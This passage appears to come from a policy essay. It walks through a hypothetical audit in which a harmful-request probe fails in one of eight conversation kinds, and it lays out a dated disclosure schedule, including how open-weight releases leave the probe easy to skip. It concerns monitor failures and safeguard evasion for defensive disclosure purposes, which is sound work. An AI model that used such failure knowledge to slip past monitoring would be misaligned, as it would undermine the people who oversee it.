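Suppose the company's probe had to catch at least 90% of harmful requests in each of eight kinds of conversation. It succeeded in seven but caught only 61% in the eighth. The company's model is hosted. The auditors finish on 1 March and have already announced that they will publish a verdict on 15 April.

1. *1 March.* The auditors give the company everything, including the exact components and the conversations that the probe missed. They tell the other four developers which kind of conversation caused the failure, so that each can test its own probe. The company sends conversations of that kind to a slower classifier in the meantime.
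2. *31 March.* The company has retrained the probe. The auditors test it on new conversations, because the company may have trained it on the old ones, and it now catches 92% in the eighth kind.
3. *15 April.* The auditors publish their method and a verdict on both versions of the probe. They report that the old one fell below the standard in one of eight kinds of conversation, without naming which one.
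4. *30 May.* After 90 days, they publish the failure condition in general terms, even if some developers have not finished their repairs. The conversations that defeated the old probe remain available only to vetted readers.

This schedule may not suit all five developers. Suppose one of them lets anyone download its model and probe. People who want to misuse the model can run it without the probe, so keeping the failure secret doesn't stop them. Secrecy does protect businesses that offer the model to customers with the old probe running, but only until someone else finds the flaw. The developer may not know who these businesses are, so a public notice with a replacement probe may be the only way to reach them. It should publish that notice as soon as the replacement works, even though attackers could compare the two probes and learn something about the flaw.

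If the hosted company's retrained probe had also failed, the auditors should still have published the verdict on 15 April so that nobody relied on the probe alone. They might reasonably have kept the failure condition restricted beyond 30 May, but only until a new fixed date and only if tests showed that the slower classifier caught what the probe missed.
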